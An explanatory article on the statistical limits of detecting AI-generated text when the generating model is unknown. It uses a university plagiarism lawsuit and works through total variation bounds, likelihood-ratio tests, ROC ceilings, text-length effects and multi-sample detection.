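# Limits on detecting machine-generated text when the generator is unknown

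## What a text detector is asked to decide

AI-text detection means judging from a finished text whether a person or a language model wrote it. Schools, publishers and online platforms do this with software that usually returns a single number. Often they have only the text, with no record of how it was written and no knowledge of which model may have written it.

In November 2024 a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York handed in a history essay on Christianity and Islam. His professor gave it a zero and reported him for using AI. The evidence included a score of "100%" from the AI detector sold by Turnitin, which also checks student work for copied text. According to Newsday, the professor also wrote that the essay lacked the student's voice. The accusation named Grammarly, a writing assistant that can both correct grammar and draft prose, but the score did not identify a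 model. The student denied using AI. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both put the chance of AI writing at 0%.

The student sued, and in January 2026 the judge annulled the university's finding (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*). She did so because the professor had sent a later email that undercut his own accusation, the student did not have an adviser of his choice, and the official who issued the finding also decided the appeal, without considering the other two detectors' results. The court did not decide who wrote the essay. The three detectors had disagreed about it, so at least one of them was wrong.

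The 100% is also easy to misread. Turnitin says its current system scores each sentence between 0 and 1, labels those above a threshold as AI, and reports the percentage of sentences with that label. If the 2024 version worked the same way, 100% meant that every sentence it evaluated scored above the threshold, not that there was a 100% probability that a machine wrote the essay. For documents of only a few hundred words, Turnitin expects mostly "all or nothing" results because the model makes its prediction on a single segment.

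Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, compares detecting machine-generated text with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with unseen respondents and tries to tell the machine from the person. Turing's interrogator can follow up an odd answer with another question, but a detector gets only a fixed string of words, so it has to rely on statistical regularities in them.

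### Texts as draws from a distribution

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and then draws one. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) illustrates this with invented numbers, treating each word as one token. After "The sun", the probability of "is" is 0.40, "was" 0.25 and "also" 0.20. If the model draws "also", the probability that "rises" comes next is 0.88, because of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises*. If it draws "is", the probability of "rises" is only 0.001, and that of "shining" is 0.45.

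Multiplying these numbers gives the probability of a whole continuation. "Also rises" has probability 0.20 × 0.88 = 0.176, "is shining" has 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18, and the ungrammatical "is rises" has 0.0004. The same rule covers an essay of any length:

P(text | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × p(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

A model therefore gives a probability to every possible text, so it is a distribution over texts. Besides the model's weights, this distribution depends on the prompt and the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities before each draw. Changing either one changes every factor in the product. A temperature of 0.5, for example, squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. In the example above, "is" would rise from 0.40 to about 0.58 and "also" would fall from 0.20 to about 0.15.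 "Generator" here therefore means the combination of model, prompt and sampling settings.

Many detectors condense these probabilities into perplexity, a per-token measure of how unlikely a text is under a given model. The perplexity of a text of N tokens is the text's probability raised to the power −1/N. "Also rises" has a perplexity of about 2.4, and "is rises" has one of 50. The model that supplies the probabilities is called the scoring model, and it may not be the model that wrote the text.

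The comparison also needs a probability distribution for human writing. Schnell imagines two lotteries over all possible essays. One gives each essay the probability that a human would write it, and the other the probability that an AI would. Nobody can compute the human probabilities, and they would differ between, say, schoolchildren and lawyers. Experiments use a collection of human writing instead. Radvand and colleagues used news articles, Wikipedia passages and stories posted on Reddit.

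A detector chooses between two hypotheses, that a text came from the human distribution or that it came from a generator. Many real documents mix human and generated text, but the simplest version of the problem ignores this. Either source can produce ordinary prose, so a single text rarely rules one out. The overlap between the two distributions, which statisticians measure by total variation distance, limits how accurate any detector can be.

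### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) defines a detector as a function that takes a text and returns a number. If the number is at or above a threshold, the user treats the text as AI-generated.

The number can come from a trained detector, a classifier fitted to labelled examples of human and machine writing. Turnitin, which uses one, says that its model learns statistical patterns from training data, that it was not programmed to look for perplexity or any other single signal, and that its individual predictions may not always have a simple explanation. Zero-shot detectors compute a statistic, such as perplexity, from a scoring model without training on labelled examples.

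Any detector can make two kinds of error. It can flag a human text, which is a false positive, or fail to flag a machine text, which is a false negative. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that the detector flags. The true positive rate (TPR), which statisticians also call power, is the share of machine texts that it flags. The table gives invented counts for a detector that scores 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts from 0 to 1.

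| Threshold | Human texts flagged | Machine texts flagged | Machine texts missed | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 900 | 100 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 30 | 750 | 250 | 3% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 500 | 500 | 1% | 50% |

With a higher threshold, the detector wrongly flags less human text but misses more machine text. All three rows use the same detector, so a TPR means little without the corresponding FPR. Neither rate depends on how common machine text is, but the share of flags that are correct does.

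Plotting the TPR against the FPR at every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, counting a tie as half. Joining the three points in the table and the two ends of the curve with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.93, but the same detector misses half of all machine texts when it may flag only 1% of human ones. The AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that no school would accept, so researchers often also report the TPR at a fixed low FPR, commonly 1%.

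### What the detector's user may know about the generator

Three situations are possible, and they differ in what the user can do with the text.

In the most favourable case, the user can compute the generator's probabilities. Developers of open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma publish the weights, so anyone with the hardware can calculate the probability the model assigns to each token of an essay. According to Radvand and colleagues, some closed services also return token probabilities, including OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, Cohere's chat interface and, for some models, Google's Gemini. But an essay normally arrives without the prompt that produced it, and the probabilities after "The sun" are different from those after a page of instructions followed by "The sun". A user with the right weights but the wrong prompt can therefore only approximate the generator's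 probabilities.

Other services let a user collect output but show no probabilities; Radvand and colleagues give Anthropic's Claude interface as an example. They estimate the probabilities by counting. For each position in the text, the user gives the model the preceding tokens, draws the next token many times and records how often each candidate appears. If "also" comes up 200 times in 1,000 draws, its estimated probability is 0.20. A 300-token text at 1,000 draws per position takes 300,000 draws, and a token with a true probability of one in ten thousand will usually not appear. A user can also collect whole texts from the service and train a classifier on them, which works best when the prompts resemble those the suspected writers used.

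In the third case, the one at Adelphi, the user has neither probabilities nor samples from the generator because nobody has identified it. Even with access to a hundred other models, the user has to score the text with a stand-in or rely on a classifier trained on other models' output. It is an open question whether evidence from those models carries over to the one that wrote the text.

Researchers do not agree on labels for these situations. "White-box" fairly consistently means access to the generator's probabilities; *Variation is the Key* (2026), for instance, reserves it for direct access to the raw numbers from which a model computes them. The meaning of "black-box" varies more. Radvand and colleagues use it for a model that they can sample, and "no-access" for one that they cannot. In *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026), "black-box" means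 that the detector works without knowledge of the source model, and a single small model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, supplies the probabilities for most of the methods compared. A result for "black-box" detection may therefore concern a generator that the researchers could query at will or one about which they assumed nothing.

### Why the generator is usually unknown

There are many candidate models, and the number keeps growing. Turnitin's help page, which mentions an update from October 2026, lists 33 models whose English output the company says it can detect. The newest, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, date from March 2026. Such a list goes out of date quickly. According to his acknowledgements, Schnell drafted and checked his paper in September 2026 with GPT-5.6 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, none of which are on Turnitin's list. A detector may still catch text from an unlisted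 model, since related models can write alike, but readers can't tell from the list whether it will.

Other models are not available to the public. Radvand and colleagues mention in-house systems at Purdue University, the University of Michigan, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Samsung, which outsiders normally cannot query. Anyone can also fine-tune an open-weight model (continue its training on texts of their choice) without telling anybody. The experiments by Radvand and colleagues included GPT-NeoX Erebus, a model trained on stories and novels.

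Correctly guessing the model's name only partly specifies the generator. Schnell lists other things that change the distribution: the version, the prompt, the system instructions (standing directions from the service's operator), the sampling settings, fine-tuning, any documents the model retrieved, and later translation or revision. A student who asks for "a five-paragraph essay" and one who pastes in three of their own old essays and asks for a fourth in the same style are using different generators, even if both use the same chatbot.

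The user's question also matters. Radvand and colleagues build one test for whether a particular known model wrote a text, which suits a university that has banned that model. If the answer is no, the author may be a person or any other model. The professor at Adelphi needed to know whether any model had written the essay, and the possible models form a huge family of distributions, most of which he could not have examined.

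### Watermarks and records

Watermarks, provider logs and signed drafting records address a different problem, because they change the generator or add evidence beyond the words. A watermark alters how the model picks tokens. It may, for instance, make a secret subset of the vocabulary slightly more likely, and someone who knows the rule can then test for the excess. A provider that logs its output can check whether a text matches something its model wrote. Ghosal and colleagues class both as "prepared" detection and separate them from "post-hoc" methods, which start from the finished text. A signed record of drafts adds evidence of how the document was written, although, as Schnell notes, a valid signature does not prove that the recorded history is true or complete. All of these need somebody's cooperation in advance, the provider's for watermarks and logs and the writer's for drafts. The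 EU's AI Act now compels some of this cooperation by requiring providers to mark AI output, including text, in machine-readable form. The duty began on 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems already on the market. The code is a voluntary way to meet that duty, and the Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, the code's measures for providers include digitally signed metadata and imperceptible watermarks, while logging is optional. When someone privately runs a model from downloaded weights, with no watermark in its sampling code, a reader has only the words to go on.

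## The best possible detector for one known generator

Suppose someone has only the words of a text, but can compute the probability of any text under both the one suspected generator and the distribution of human writing, which nobody knows in practice. They will still make mistakes if some texts could have come from either source, and the overlap between the two distributions determines how many.

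### The smallest possible error

Write H(x) for the probability of a text x under the human distribution and M(x) for its probability under the generator. Schnell derives the smallest possible error for the case where human and machine texts are equally common. The best guess for any text is the source that gives it the higher probability. The guess is wrong when the text came from the other source, so each text adds half of the smaller of H(x) and M(x) to the error rate. Summing over all texts gives

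smallest average error = ½ × Σ min{H(x), M(x)}

The sum is the overlap. It equals 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if no text can come from both. Total variation distance (TV) is one minus this overlap, so

smallest average error = (1 − TV) / 2

TV is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of texts. The difference is largest for the set of all texts that are more probable under the generator than under the human distribution. Summing M(x) − H(x) over that set gives one minus the overlap, so the two definitions agree.

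Suppose, for example, that people write only four phrases, a, b, c and d, each a quarter of the time, and a generator writes only a and b, each half of the time. The overlap is ¼ + ¼ = ½, so TV is 0.5 and the smallest average error is 25%. The best detector labels a and b as machine text and c and d as human. It catches every machine text and wrongly flags half of the human ones.

Zero error requires a TV of 1, meaning that the two sources can never produce the same text. That seems unlikely for ordinary prose, but the overlap could still be tiny. At a TV of 0.999, the smallest average error is 0.05%. The identity holds for any pair of distributions, so only evidence about actual writing can show how large the overlap is.

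The formula also assumes equal numbers of human and machine texts. If only one text in ten comes from the generator, the rule with the fewest errors flags a text only when M(x) is more than nine times H(x). In the toy example M(x) is never more than twice H(x), so that rule flags nothing, misses every machine text, and is wrong about 10% of the time.

### The likelihood-ratio rule

Average error weights both kinds of mistake equally. A university would usually rather hold the FPR at a low level, such as 1%, and catch as many machine texts as it can within that limit. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved the general form of this problem in 1933. The best detector ranks texts by the likelihood ratio, M(x) / H(x), and flags those with the highest ratios.

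Flagging a text x adds H(x) to the FPR and M(x) to the TPR, so the ratio M(x)/H(x) is the TPR gained per unit of FPR. The detector flags texts from the highest ratio down until its FPR reaches 1%. Any other rule with the same FPR skips some texts with a higher ratio and flags some with a lower one, and swapping them would raise the TPR. If flagging a whole group of texts with equal ratios would push the FPR above 1%, the detector flags a random share of that group.

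The probabilities of real essays are extremely small, but the ratio can still be informative. A 300-token essay with a perplexity of 10 under the generator has a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰. If its probability under the human distribution were 10⁻³⁰³, the ratio would be 1,000, which is strong evidence that the generator wrote it. Schnell uses the logarithm of the ratio as an ideal evidence score, which is zero when the evidence favours neither source. Taking logarithms turns the product over tokens into a sum, so each token adds a little evidence for one source or the other.

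Perplexity depends on only one term of this ratio, M(x). A nursery rhyme has a high probability under most language models and so a low perplexity, but people also write it down often, so its likelihood ratio may be close to 1. A detector that uses only M(x) cannot distinguish text that is typical of the machine from text that is easy for anybody to predict. As Schnell notes, a cruder score can reduce the separation between the two sources but cannot increase it.

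### Ceilings on the TPR and the AUROC

At any threshold, the texts that a detector flags form a set. The TPR is the generator's probability for that set, and the FPR is the human probability for the same set. The two cannot differ by more than the largest difference over all sets, so

TPR ≤ FPR + TV

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi et al., 2023) states the same fact as a lower bound on the sum of the two error rates, FPR + (1 − TPR) ≥ 1 − TV, and calls it Le Cam's lemma. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies the bound to detectors that return any flagging probability between 0 and 1. Such a detector maximizes TPR − FPR by always flagging text where M(x) exceeds H(x) and never flagging elsewhere, so randomness does not help.

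Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this inequality into a ceiling on the AUROC. On a plot of TPR against FPR, the ROC curve has to stay below a line that starts at height TV, rises at 45 degrees and stays flat once it reaches 1. The part of the unit square above that line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting it from the whole square gives

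AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = ½ + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Smallest average error | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 11% | 0.595 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 51% | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 91% | 0.995 |

An AUROC of 0.9 needs a TV of at least 0.55. Catching 90% of machine texts at a 1% FPR needs at least 0.89.

The ceilings hold for any two distributions. Sadasivan and colleagues mention that H could describe one person's writing and M the output of a model trained to imitate it. If the imitation is close, a detector must either flag many of that person's texts or miss most of the model's.

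### Two generators at the same distance

TV and the AUROC each reduce a comparison between two distributions to one number, which can hide what matters most to a user. In the next table, humans still write a, b, c and d equally often. Generator 1 is from the earlier example. Generator 2 writes e, a phrase no human uses, half of the time and otherwise copies the human distribution. Generator 3 also writes e half of the time but otherwise writes only c and d.

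| | Humans | Generator 1 | Generator 2 | Generator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 0 |
| b | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 0 |
| c | 25% | 0 | 12.5% | 25% |
| d | 25% | 0 | 12.5% | 25% |
| e | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| TV from humans | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best AUROC | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Best TPR at 1% FPR | | 2% | 50.5% | 51% |

Generators 1 and 2 have the same TV and the same AUROC, but at a 1% FPR the best detector catches 2% of the texts from Generator 1 and 50.5% of the texts from Generator 2. Generator 1 writes only a and b, which make up half of all human text. To keep the FPR at 1%, the detector can flag only 2% of them, so it catches 2% of Generator 1's texts. Generator 2 writes e half the time, and people never write it, so the detector can flag every e and reach a TPR of 50% with no false positives. Flagging a random 1% of the other phrases then raises the FPR to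 1% and the TPR to 50.5%.

A language model that stays within a narrow range of ordinary prose is more like Generator 1, and one with a verbal habit that no person shares is more like Generator 2. A user who will accept only a very low FPR needs the second kind of difference. The contrast can be greater at a larger TV. At a TV of 0.9, the best TPR at a 1% FPR can be anywhere from 10% to 91%, depending on how the generator's text differs from human writing. It is 10% when the generator produces only texts from a set that makes up a tenth of human writing, in the same relative proportions as humans do.

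The best AUROC varies less. The best detector always reaches TPR = FPR + TV at one threshold, where it flags exactly the texts with M(x) greater than H(x). By choosing at random between that rule, flagging nothing and flagging everything, it can also reach any point on the straight lines from that point on the ROC curve to (0, 0) and (1, 1). The area under those lines is (1 + TV)/2, so the best AUROC is at least that large. It lies between 0.55 and 0.595 for a TV of 0.1, between 0.75 and 0.875 for 0.5, and between 0.95 and 0.995 for 0.9.

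Meeting the ceiling at one threshold is much easier than following it along the whole curve. With Generator 1, the curve stays below the ceiling until the FPR reaches 50%, where the detector catches every machine text. With Generator 2, the curve starts on the ceiling at an FPR of zero, then stays below it until the detector flags everything. With Generator 3, the curve follows the ceiling all the way, and the AUROC reaches 0.875. The slope of the best ROC curve at any point is the likelihood ratio of the texts the detector starts flagging there, and the rising part of the ceiling has a slope of 1. So the curve can stay on the ceiling only if every text is impossible for humans, impossible for the generator or equally probable under both. Sadasivan and colleagues construct such a pair of human and machine distributions to prove that their AUROC bound cannot be lowered in general, but a real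 language model is unlikely to fit this description.

Chakraborty and colleagues object that such a special pair is unnecessary, because the likelihood-ratio detector attains the limit for any two distributions. They are right about the sum of the two errors, which the detector minimises at a single threshold. But their proof then sets the best detector's AUROC equal to the ceiling. Generator 1 is a counterexample, because its best detector has an AUROC of 0.75 and the ceiling is 0.875. Using the lower value, (1 + TV)/2, changes only the constant in their result on longer texts.

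Actual detector scores show the same gap. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) fits normal curves to the scores from a simple detector based on a passage's log-likelihood. For 200-token passages, the human scores have a mean of −3.46 and a standard deviation of 0.42, and the machine scores have a mean of −3.00 and a standard deviation of 0.46. These curves have a TV of about 0.40 and an AUROC of about 0.77. A TV of 0.40 limits the TPR to about 41% at a 1% FPR, but thresholding these scores gives only about 13%. The TV between the passages themselves may be higher than 0.40, because a single average discards most of the information in them.

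### An objection from pseudorandom numbers

Language models choose their tokens using a pseudorandom number generator, which computes a long sequence of numbers from a short seed. According to Sadasivan and colleagues, the watermarking researcher John Kirchenbauer and his co-authors argued that the AUROC bound therefore places almost no limit on detectors. With a 64-bit seed, a model can give at most 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, different replies to a particular prompt. These are a tiny share of all possible 300-token texts, and a person would almost never write one of them by chance. A detector that flagged exactly those replies would make almost no mistakes, so the true TV is close to 1.

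Sadasivan and colleagues accept that such a detector exists in theory, but argue that nobody could run it without the seed. They define a computational version of TV as the largest difference that any polynomial-time test can find. Polynomial time is the usual formal standard for a calculation that stays feasible as its input grows. No feasible test can distinguish the output of a good cryptographic number generator from true randomness by more than a tiny amount, ε. The bound therefore still holds for feasible detectors, with its ceiling raised by ε, if TV refers to an idealised model with true randomness. This argument depends on the quality of the number generator, since a predictable one with few possible seeds could leave a trace that a patient investigator might find.

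### Estimating the distance between real texts

We can read the toy example's TV off the table, but nobody can compute H(x) for real writing. Counting how often each essay appears doesn't help, because almost every essay is unique. Two piles of 1,000 essays by the same group of students would normally have no essay in common, so comparing the raw counts would give a TV of 1, although the true value is 0.

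Researchers can instead measure a lower bound on TV. Since no detector's TPR can exceed its FPR by more than TV, the difference between the two rates on fresh texts is a lower bound, subject to sampling error. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, that difference equals 2 × accuracy − 1. *ArguGPT* (2023) reports that a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, a neural network that can be trained to classify text, identified essays by GPT models with about 99% accuracy. On a balanced test, that implies a TV of at least about 0.98 between those essays and the human ones. An AUROC also gives a lower bound, since Sadasivan's inequality can be rearranged to TV ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC)).

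A poor detection result proves much less than a good one. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) found that people trying to tell human text from machine text were right 57.9% of the time for GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time, about chance, for GPT-3. They were about as confident in their answers for both models. The GPT-3 result shows that these readers could not use whatever difference there was, and it is compatible with any total variation distance (TV) between human and GPT-3 text from 0 to nearly 1.

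Software can fail in the same way. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) tested several classifiers on sentences from conference peer reviews with a known share of machine-written text. Regardless of that share, RADAR flagged almost every sentence and Deepfake Text Detect flagged almost none, so TPR minus FPR was near zero for both. The results of a classifier based on BERT, a relative of RoBERTa, did vary with the share, so the sentences contained usable evidence. The researchers suspect that the other classifiers were trained on general web text that differed too much from peer reviews.

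Sadasivan and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 and a collection of articles from ten subject areas provide an even clearer case. OpenAI's large RoBERTa detector caught 0.6% of the machine texts at a 1% FPR, which is worse than flagging at random. Its AUROC on the same texts was 0.86, which implies a TV of at least 0.47. DetectGPT, a zero-shot detector that compares a text's probability with those of slightly altered versions, caught 66.9% at a 1% FPR in its strongest setting. Its AUROC of 0.976 raises the lower bound on TV to 0.78. Someone who had tried only the RoBERTa detector, and only at a low FPR, could have concluded that the human and machine articles were indistinguishable.

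Attempts to estimate TV directly have the same problems. Chakraborty and colleagues compared 500 human passages with 500 GPT-2 passages from each of two collections, news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. They computed the TV between the frequencies of word sequences in the human and GPT-2 text. As they increased the sequence length from one word to six, their estimate of the best detector's AUROC rose from 58% to 97%. Longer sequences contain more evidence, but they are also rarer. Even two batches of 500 passages by the same writers would share few six-word sequences, so comparing raw frequencies would also give a large TV between them. This may explain some of the rise.

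Sadasivan and colleagues tested whether stronger models write text that is closer to human text. An earlier version of their paper estimated the TV between WebText, a collection of web pages, and the output of the small, medium, large and XL sizes of GPT-2 (2019). They trained a separate RoBERTa classifier for each combination of model size and text length (25, 50, 75 and 100 tokens). They chose the threshold with the largest gap between TPR and FPR on one set of texts and measured the gap on another. The paper plots the estimates without listing the numbers, but the plot clearly shows that the estimated TV falls as model size increases.

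They repeated the procedure with three GPT-3 models, Ada, Babbage and Curie, listed from least to most capable. Each model received the first hundred tokens of a human text as a prompt and continued it at a temperature of 0.4. On WebText the estimate for Curie was the lowest at every length, but Babbage's was higher than Ada's. On abstracts of scientific papers the estimates fell from Ada to Babbage to Curie at most lengths.

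Each of these estimates is only a lower bound, so a drop from one model to the next may mean that the next model is closer to human writing, or only that the classifier is worse at finding the differences that remain. The latest version of the paper avoids this problem in one experiment by using artificial data. The researchers trained small neural networks of different sizes to imitate an invented distribution over short sequences from a small vocabulary, then computed the TV exactly. It fell as the networks grew. For real text, they mapped the vocabulary onto five "meta-tokens" and again found a smaller distance for larger GPT-2 models. That mapping can hide differences between the original texts, so it too gives only a lower bound. All of these results are for models from 2019 and 2020, most of them continuing web pages for a hundred tokens or fewer, and they give no value for a current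 chatbot that writes a whole essay on request.

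## How text length and model quality change the limit

The total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing depends on how much text the detector sees. One word is rarely enough to identify its source, but if a model uses some words slightly more often than people do, the differences can add up to strong evidence over a long essay. A better language model tends to have smaller differences, so a detector needs more text to find them. In 2020 three researchers at Salesforce published a formula that covers both effects.

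### Evidence per token

The log-likelihood ratio is a sum over tokens. Each token contributes its log probability under the generator minus its log probability under the human distribution, both given the preceding text. In human text these contributions have a negative average, and the size of that average is the KL divergence per token. If it is 0.02 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), a single token shifts the likelihood ratio by about 2% on average, which is very weak evidence. Over 500 tokens the shifts add up to 10 nats, so a typical human text is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more probable under the human distribution than under the generator.

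Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, applied a known result on hypothesis tests to this sum. If the FPR stays fixed while the number of tokens n grows, the best detector's miss rate, which is one minus its TPR, falls roughly as

miss rate ≈ exp(−n × KL)

where

KL = cross-entropy of the model on human text − entropy of human text

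The cross-entropy is the average of −log p over the tokens of human text, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. It is the logarithm of the model's perplexity on human text, and developers train base models to minimise it. The entropy is the lowest cross-entropy any model can reach. It is the same for every model, so any reduction in cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. A KL divergence of 0.02 means that the model's perplexity on human text is 2% above the lowest possible value. According to the formula, halving the divergence doubles the length of text a detector needs for the same miss rate.

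An invented generator shows where the formula comes from. It copies human writing, except that each token has a 2% chance of being a symbol no person uses. Its KL divergence is −log 0.98, or about 0.02. A detector that flags every text containing the symbol never flags human text. It misses a machine text of n tokens only if the symbol never appears, which has probability 0.98ⁿ = exp(−n × KL). The miss rate is 13% at 100 tokens and 0.004% at 500.

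Evidence in real text is usually spread over more tokens. If every token contributes a little, so that the log-likelihood ratio follows a normal curve, its mean is −n × KL for human texts and +n × KL for machine texts, and its variance is 2n × KL for both. At a 1% FPR the best TPR is Φ(√(2n × KL) − 2.33), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal curve. With a KL divergence of 0.02, the TPR is 37% at 100 tokens and 98% at 500.

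| KL per token | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 37% | 69% | 98% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 0.01 | 18% | 37% | 80% | 98% | >99.9% |
| 0.005 | 9% | 18% | 46% | 80% | 98% |

At 100 tokens and a KL divergence of 0.02, the detector catches about 87% of the texts with the strange symbol but only 37% of those with diffuse evidence. The formula is therefore a poor guide to short texts, because it describes the trend as n becomes very large and leaves out the additional misses that come from keeping the FPR at 1%. Even at 500 tokens, it gives a miss rate of about 0.005%, while the normal curves give 1.6%.

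Varshney and colleagues first state the formula for tokens drawn independently of each other. They assert that this case is the easiest for a detector and so bounds performance on real text, but dependence between tokens can make detection easier. Suppose people type the letters a and b at random with equal probability, and a model strictly alternates between them. Each letter makes up half of both kinds of text, so a detector that treated the letters as independent draws could not tell the two apart. A detector that used their order would almost never be wrong after 20 letters, because a person would alternate perfectly only about twice in a million tries.

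Their extension to dependent tokens avoids this problem. It replaces the KL divergence with its long-run average per token, given the preceding text, and assumes that the statistics of the language stay stable over a long text. To find a limit that would hold for future models, they also treated a model as a table of next-token frequencies that gets more accurate with more training text. That part depends on a conjecture. As printed, the conjecture uses a distance per token, which does not grow with text length, to bound a divergence that does, so it could hold at best for the divergence per token.

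### Several texts from one source

Sadasivan and colleagues had concluded from the AUROC ceiling that detection becomes impossible as TV shrinks. Chakraborty and colleagues replied that the ceiling applies only to the amount of text in hand. With a TV of 0.1, no detector can exceed an AUROC of 0.595 on one sample, but a moderator who suspects that a social media account is a bot may have hundreds of posts. If the samples are independent and all come from one source, the TV between n human samples and n machine samples approaches 1 exponentially:

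TV for n samples = 1 − exp(−n × C + smaller terms)

C is the Chernoff information, which is −log of the smallest value of Σ M(x)^α H(x)^(1−α) over α between 0 and 1. The sum is 1 for identical distributions and shrinks as they overlap less. C is smaller than the KL divergence because the detector now has to reduce both kinds of error together. For the normal curves above, C is a quarter of the KL divergence, and the TV is 0.68 for 100 tokens and 0.97 for 500.

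The paper's main theorem gives a number of samples sufficient for a given AUROC. The proof uses the set of possible samples whose probability differs most between the human and machine distributions, a difference equal to TV. The detector counts how many of the n samples fall into that set and compares the count with the midpoint between the average counts for human and machine text. For either source, the chance that the count falls on the wrong side of the midpoint is at most exp(−n × TV²/2), so a number of samples of order 1/TV² suffices. For an AUROC of 0.99 at a TV of 0.1, the paper's formula gives 530 samples. This formula assumes that the best detector always reaches the AUROC ceiling. Using the lowest AUROC that the best detector can have at a given TV instead gives about 920.

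The theorem uses the symbol Ω, which means "at least of this order", but the proof shows only that this many samples are enough. Some generators can be detected with far fewer. Suppose people write phrase a half of the time and phrase b the other half. A generator that writes phrase a 60% of the time and phrase b the rest of the time has a TV of 0.1. So does a generator that copies people exactly nine times out of ten and otherwise writes a phrase that no person uses. The table shows how many samples the best detector needs for an AUROC of 0.99 with each kind of generator, at a TV of 0.1 and at a TV of 0.01.

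| TV for one sample | Slight shift between common phrases | Phrase no person uses | Enough for any generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 270 | 38 | about 920 |
| 0.01 | about 27,000 | about 390 | about 92,000 |

When the TV falls by a factor of ten, detecting the slight shift takes a hundred times as many samples, while detecting the strange phrase takes only ten times as many. The squared Hellinger distance, 1 − Σ√(H(x)M(x)), explains the difference. The sum in this formula multiplies across independent samples, so the number of samples needed for reliable detection is always of the order of one divided by the squared distance. The squared distance can be as large as the TV or as small as about half the square of the TV. At a TV of 0.1, it is 0.051 for the strange phrase and 0.005 for the slight shift. The number of samples needed therefore lies between order 1/TV and order 1/TV²,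 and a model with a few peculiar habits is much easier to detect than one with the same TV and only a slight shift.

Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments support the general direction but do not test these rates. On news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, the AUROC of ready-made detectors, including OpenAI's RoBERTa classifiers and ZeroGPT, rose from around 50% to around 90% as the passages got longer. Paraphrasing the machine text with another program reduced performance by about 15%, but AUROC still rose with length. In another experiment, the AUROC of a simple word-count classifier rose from 73% to 97% when it was given two passages from the same source instead of one.

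That jump is too large to come from added evidence alone. If 73% were the best possible AUROC for one passage, the TV would be at most 0.46. Two independent passages would then have a TV of at most 1 − 0.54², or 0.71, and no detector could exceed an AUROC of about 96%. With diffuse, normally distributed evidence, the best possible AUROC would be about 81%. Either the single-passage classifier was far from the best one, or the pairs were not independent, for instance because the same passage appeared in several of them.

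### When the samples are related

Sentences in one document share a topic, so they are not independent. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem by dividing the samples into independent groups and using a number ρ to measure the dependence inside each group. They conclude that detection remains possible at any TV above zero, but their proof works only if the dependence is weak. With groups of ten sentences and a TV of 0.1, ρ has to be below about 0.056, because the correction for dependence grows as fast as the number of sentences. The conclusion still holds under stronger dependence, because the detector can keep only one sentence from each group. Those sentences are independent, so the original theorem applies with the number of groups in place of the number of sentences.

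This works only if the groups are independent. Posts by one author share that author's habits, so a hundred of them are not a hundred independent samples of human writing. Suppose authors' average detector scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and a model's average is 1 point above the typical author's. About 2% of people then have an average at least as high as the model's. With enough posts, the detector can measure an account's average very precisely, but if it flags high averages, it cannot catch the model without also flagging those people.

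The other part of the assumption, that all the texts come from one source, is false for anyone who uses a chatbot occasionally. If a person generates one post in ten, the TV between that account's posts and fully human ones is a tenth of what it would be if every post were generated. By the bounds above, the moderator needs ten to a hundred times as many posts. If a student generates a single essay, their other essays add no evidence about it, except as samples of how the student normally writes.

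### Testing a stream of texts

A moderator who checks an account after every post can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but repeated checks raise the chance of a false accusation. If a detector has a 1% FPR on single texts and the moderator declares an account a bot at the first flag, the chance of wrongly accusing a human account after n posts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% after 100 posts and more than 99% after 500. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Chen and Wang, 2024) presents a test that allows a check after every text without this problem.

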